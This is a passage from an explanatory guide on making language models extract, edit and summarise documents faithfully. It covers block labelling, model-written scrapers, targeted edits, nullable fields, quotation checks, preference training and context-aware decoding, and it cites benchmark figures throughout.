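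1. A program splits the page into blocks and makes a simplified copy of each one.
2. A small model reads the simplified blocks and labels each one 1 (main content) or 0 (menus, adverts and so on).
3. The program collects the blocks labelled 1 from the original page.

If the model outputs only labels for the blocks to keep, the text in the result always comes from the page. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) has the model list the numbers of the blocks that answer a user's query, and *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) uses line numbers for the same reason. The model also generates less text, because a label is much shorter than the paragraph it stands for. *AICC* (2025) used block labels from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to build a collection of 7.3 trillion tokens of web text.

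The model can still keep an advert or discard a paragraph, and a reader of the result couldn't tell that a paragraph was missing. Blocks can also be too large for extraction. The kettle's two prices are in the same paragraph, so returning the paragraph's location doesn't show which price is current. If the locations are XPaths, the model needs a list to choose from, because Kim and colleagues found that it did badly when it had to work them out from HTML.

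### Having the model write a converter

If a shop has thousands of similar pages, a model can read one of them and write a program that extracts the data from all the others. For the kettle page, one line of Python finds both prices:

```python
now, was = re.search(r"Now £([\d.]+) \(was £([\d.]+)\)", page_text).groups()
```

This line can't swap the prices or change a digit. On a page without a discount, it finds no match and stops with an error, which a developer will notice. But it can also fail silently, because it takes the first match on the page. If an advert for another kettle came first, the record would contain that kettle's prices.

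*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write reusable XPaths for 15 live websites. For each of 342 requests, a model wrote XPaths from one page, and software applied them to other pages with a similar layout. The best system, which used GPT-4o and first looked for the relevant area in screenshots, had an F1 of 49%, compared with 87% for people.

Lists were especially difficult for systems that worked from the HTML. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one such system scored 37% on requests for a single value and 10% on requests for a list, while people scored 87% and 89%. An XPath for a list has to match every item and nothing else, so a small mistake can drop many records at once. Newer models would probably do better, but websites also change. Yang and colleagues found that methods in which models write extraction rules had an average F1 over 15% lower on updated sites than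 on old saved copies.

A program may also extract less than a model that reads every page. *SCRIBES* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on groups of similar pages. gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 40.4% when it read each page itself, and 34.3% when it wrote a script from one page and ran it on the whole group. Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, rewarding it when a script written for one page also worked on the others. That model reached 33.2%, but only about 20% on content with nested lists.

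Scripts save input tokens once a site has at least four similar pages. Writing one takes about 3.7 times as many input tokens as reading a page's plain text, because the model needs the HTML, but the script can then process the other pages. In a larger run covering 113,129 pages, the trained model read only 4,661, and its scripts processed the rest. *Making Failure Safe* (2026) describes a similar system, BardeenAgent, in which a model works out the steps once and a program repeats them. It cost a third as much per row but found only 66.2% of what it should have.

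Code is most useful when a task involves selecting or combining records. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, gave 15 models 1,298 questions about JSON data from services such as hotel booking. The models either answered directly or wrote Python to find the answer. The table shows how GPT-4o's results changed when it wrote code:

| Task | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
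|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 1% | 14% |
| Select entries that meet a condition | 26% | 8% |
| Combine entries, for example in a total | 40% | 2% |

All 15 models did better with code on the last two kinds of task, but ten did better without it when they only had to look up a value. A program can fail on details that the schema doesn't mention, such as prices stored as text beginning with "USD". Programs written by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost always ran, so most of their mistakes produced no error message.

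Having the model write a conversion program also suits long tables, because the program can be the same length for ten rows or 10,000. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of DataMorpher, which writes and runs code instead of generating the converted data. A program can still skip rows, so its output needs to be checked against the identifiers in the source.

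### Replacing only what changes

For a small edit, a model can write the old passage and the new one, and software can swap them without changing the rest of the file. The tools in the DELEGATE-52 test had no command for this.

The way the model describes the edit matters a great deal. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on several formats and measured how often its edited programs passed their tests:

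| What the model writes | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.1% |
| Changed lines, located by line number | 14.1% to 37.7% |
| Changed lines with at least three lines of surrounding code | 54.4% |
| Every function that changes, in full | 57.3% |
| Changed functions or the whole program, whichever is shorter | 58.0% |

The model often got line numbers wrong, even when the input included them. Replacing complete functions worked about as well as rewriting everything, and choosing whichever format was shorter cut time and cost by more than 30% on long programs. These results may understate the benefit of targeted edits, because the tests check only whether the program works, so a rewrite that deleted a comment would still pass.

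Search-and-replace editing fails if the software can't tell which passage to replace. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) found that edits derived from the correct answers reproduced those answers only 81% to 94% of the time, because some passages occurred more than once. If the text to be replaced doesn't occur exactly once, the software should therefore reject the edit and ask the model to include more of the surrounding text.

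Liu proposes a different method, in which the model writes commands to copy lines or insert new text. Correcting the postage in the four-entry ledger would take three commands: copy entries 1 and 2, write a new entry 3, and copy entry 4. In Liu's test documents, copied lines could supply 74% to 98% of the tokens in the correct result, depending on the collection. Software could insert a copied passage 7 to 303 times as fast as a model could write it.

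The copying is exact, but the model still has to choose the right lines. When Liu randomly moved the start and end of each copied passage by up to one line, the share of perfect documents fell from 100% to 15%. A small model trained to write these commands produced exactly the right program in 12% to 17% of bug-fixing tests.

### Letting fields stay empty

When the documents vary too much for a converter, the model usually has to write the values itself. The schema can then give it a way to report that a value is missing:

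```json
"weight_kg": {
  "type": ["number", "null"],
  "description": "Weight in kilograms. Use null if the page does not state it."
}
```

The schema should require the field even if its value can be null. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which describes a dataset extracted from research articles, points out that a missing field can mean either that the article didn't report the value or that the model missed it. An explicit null can also be wrong, but it shows that the model didn't skip the field.

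In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 used the option to decline, but most of the other models didn't. Adding an instruction may sometimes help. When Usman told the models not to infer sentiment, most did no better, but Phi-4, an open-weight model, went from inventing a reaction every time to returning only nulls. That small test used forms with no official way to decline, so it doesn't show how well an instruction works together with an optional field.

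Usman's support tickets offer some reassurance that cautious models won't respond to such an option by leaving out values that are in the source. When the transcript was present, the Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. When one transcript was missing, Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the schema and returned its own record with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A schema could include fields for a status and a reason, so that a program can handle the refusal automatically.

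If a field can't be null, its placeholder should be hard to mistake for real data. *SO-Bench* instructs models to write "#" in a required text field when they can't extract a value. A search for "#" will find these placeholders, whereas a weight of 0 used for the same purpose would look like a real value.

Developers comparing models also need to score empty fields sensibly. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of business documents, a correct null earns credit and an invented value in a blank field counts as an error. But when the document does give a value, a wrong answer scores no lower than a null, so a model can still gain by guessing at a smudged digit.

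### Asking for quotes and citations

A model can also quote the passage that supports each value. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system that fills in 53 fields from abstracts of case reports on sarcoma, a group of cancers. Every non-empty answer must include a supporting passage. Software checks that the passage occurs in the abstract, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. If the check fails, the software returns the answer to the model with an error message.

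After three failed attempts, the system leaves the field out of the record and logs the error. If the abstract doesn't mention a value, the system stores "unknown" or an empty list. Users can therefore tell a failed extraction from a value missing from the abstract.

This check should catch an invented weight for the kettle, because the page has no passage about weight to quote. It would miss the wrong price, because "Now £34.99 (was £49.99)" is a real quotation that contains both figures, and the software would accept it as evidence for either. If the model has to retry after a failed check, it may quote any passage that passes instead of dropping a doubtful answer.

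For a summary, the model can first copy out the important passages and then write from them. This puts the relevant text close to the summary, and a program can check the quotations by exact search. The check is necessary because models alter quotations, as the BBC's journalists found. Quoting uses extra tokens, and the summary will probably miss any fact outside the chosen passages. Accurate quotations also don't guarantee a faithful paraphrase. A model could quote the result of the coffee trial correctly and still turn it into a general claim about coffee.

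Citations link each claim back to a passage in the source. The model might end a sentence about a kettle's price with "[2]", for the second line of the source page. A program can confirm that line 2 exists, but a person or a detector has to judge whether it supports the sentence. Citations make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. In a study of cited answers, Worledge and colleagues found that checking takes longer the more the wording differs from the source.

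### Checking and revising

A system can ask a model to correct an unsupported claim instead of just flagging it. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) mentions two well-known versions. RARR retrieves evidence, looks for places where the text disagrees with it, and fixes them. In Chain-of-Verification, the model refines its answer by asking and answering questions about it.

Revision can introduce new errors, especially if the detector raises many false alarms. In the example from the previous section, a detector flagged 40 of 50 faulty summaries and 190 of 950 good ones. Suppose the revising model repairs 30 of the 40 faulty summaries. If it adds errors to 5% of the 190 good ones, it creates about ten new faulty summaries, and the total falls from 50 to about 30. If it adds errors to more than 16% of them, it creates more faulty summaries than it repairs. Letting the model change only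 the flagged sentence, while software keeps the rest unchanged, reduces this risk.

Having a model check its own work may not be enough. *Making Failure Safe* cites research in which models often failed to identify errors in code they had written. The source should also be available during revision, since a model given only its draft has nothing to correct it against.

Complicated systems need to be compared with a simple one. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tested three ways of extracting data with six models on 90 papers about intercropping (growing several crops together). Simply asking the model for the data scored highest with all six models, partly because the more complex approaches more often returned nothing. On papers where all three approaches returned something, simply asking was still best for four of the six models.

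### Training on faithful and unfaithful summaries

Another approach is to train a model to prefer faithful summaries. Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase created training pairs, each made up of a good summary and a corrupted version of it. To make the corrupted version, they had a model replace names and other specific details with false ones, then paraphrased one or more sentences and added unsupported information. The two versions were similar in style, so the model being trained had to learn from the difference in facts.

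The training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model's current probabilities with those it had before training. If G is the factor by which the probability of the good summary has changed, and B is the same factor for the bad summary, training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ(β × (ln G − ln B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Before training, G and B are both 1, so the loss is 0.69. This study sets β to 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.41.

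GPT-4o then split the trained models' summaries into statements and judged whether the source supported each one. The table shows the share of supported statements for four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Original model | Trained on good summaries only | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

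Training on the pairs helped the smallest models most. For the two larger models, it was no better than training on good summaries alone. Switching to a larger model helped more than training, since the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat every trained version of the smallest one. Even with 96% of statements supported, about a third of ten-statement summaries would contain at least one unsupported statement if errors were independent.

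Training worked better when the bad summaries were subtly wrong. The smallest model scored 77% when the bad summaries combined false details with a small amount of unsupported information, and 71% when the amount was large. Lakara and colleagues suggest that if the errors are too obvious, a model can learn to prefer the good summary's style rather than its faithfulness. Giving the model several bad summaries for each good one didn't help.

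*SCOPE* (2025) also trains models to prefer faithful text and doesn't need people to create the preference pairs. These methods all require access to the model's parameters, so they are more useful to developers than to people who use a finished product.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes how the software picks each token, without any training. The model calculates its scores for the next token twice, once with the source and once without it. The software then combines them:

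adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the source − a × score without it

The constant a sets the strength of the adjustment. Subtracting the score without the source reduces the influence of the model's stored knowledge. Take the museum that closes at 17:40, where the model's habit is to write "17:30". With a = 0.5, the scores might be:

| Next token | With the source | Without the source | Adjusted |
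|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| "30" | 3.5 | 4 | 3.25 |

If these are the only two candidates, the adjustment raises the probability of "40" from 62% to 90%.

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding and tested it on news summaries with eight models. Factual consistency scores improved for all of them. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, LLaMA 30B's score on one automatic measure rose from 76.8 to 87.8. In a summary of an article about the death of an actor named Lally, ordinary decoding produced the name "Pat Lally" and an age of 82, though neither the first name nor the age was in the passage shown. The summary produced with context-aware decoding contained only details from the article.

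Those models are now very old. On the same articles, the two models trained to follow instructions gained less, about three points each. Nearly all current models are trained this way, so the original results probably overstate what the method would add today.

The method can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it penalises text that the model would have written without the source. Suppose another museum closes at 17:30, and its page gives 17:10 as the time of last entry. The model would be likely to write "30" anyway, so the score for "30" might be 5 with or without the page. The score for "10" might be 4 with the page and 1 without it. The adjusted scores are 5 for "30" and 5.5 for "10", and the probability of the correct closing time falls from 73% to 38%.

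*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports such errors in question-answering tests. A passage stated that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris. AdaCAD and CoCoA, two newer versions that adjust *a* at each step, made the same change.

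Tao and Agrawal's remedy keeps the model's own prediction when the source hardly changes the probabilities and the model is confident. It uses the formula only when the model is unsure even with the source. It worked better than the other methods on their questions, but they counted the true answer as correct even when a passage supported a different one, whereas someone converting a document would usually want the answer given in the document.

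*Accept or Repair* (2026) checks whether the words of an answer appear in the passage, and repairs only answers that fail. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes another variant, COIECD, which treats tokens differently depending on whether the source conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. Yang, Yoon and colleagues found that AdaCAD improved every part of long outputs except the last fifth, and such methods still have this weakness when used for summaries.

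It is also less obvious what "without the source" should mean for a summary than for a question. *PrefixNLI* (2025) replaced the article with the words "[Text omitted]", while *CoCoA* (2025) asked the model to summarise a document without providing one. Either way, the model has to calculate two sets of scores for every token, which takes more computation. The software also needs access to those scores. Tao and Agrawal could not test the method on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service doesn't provide the scores, so users of such models can't add context-aware decoding themselves.
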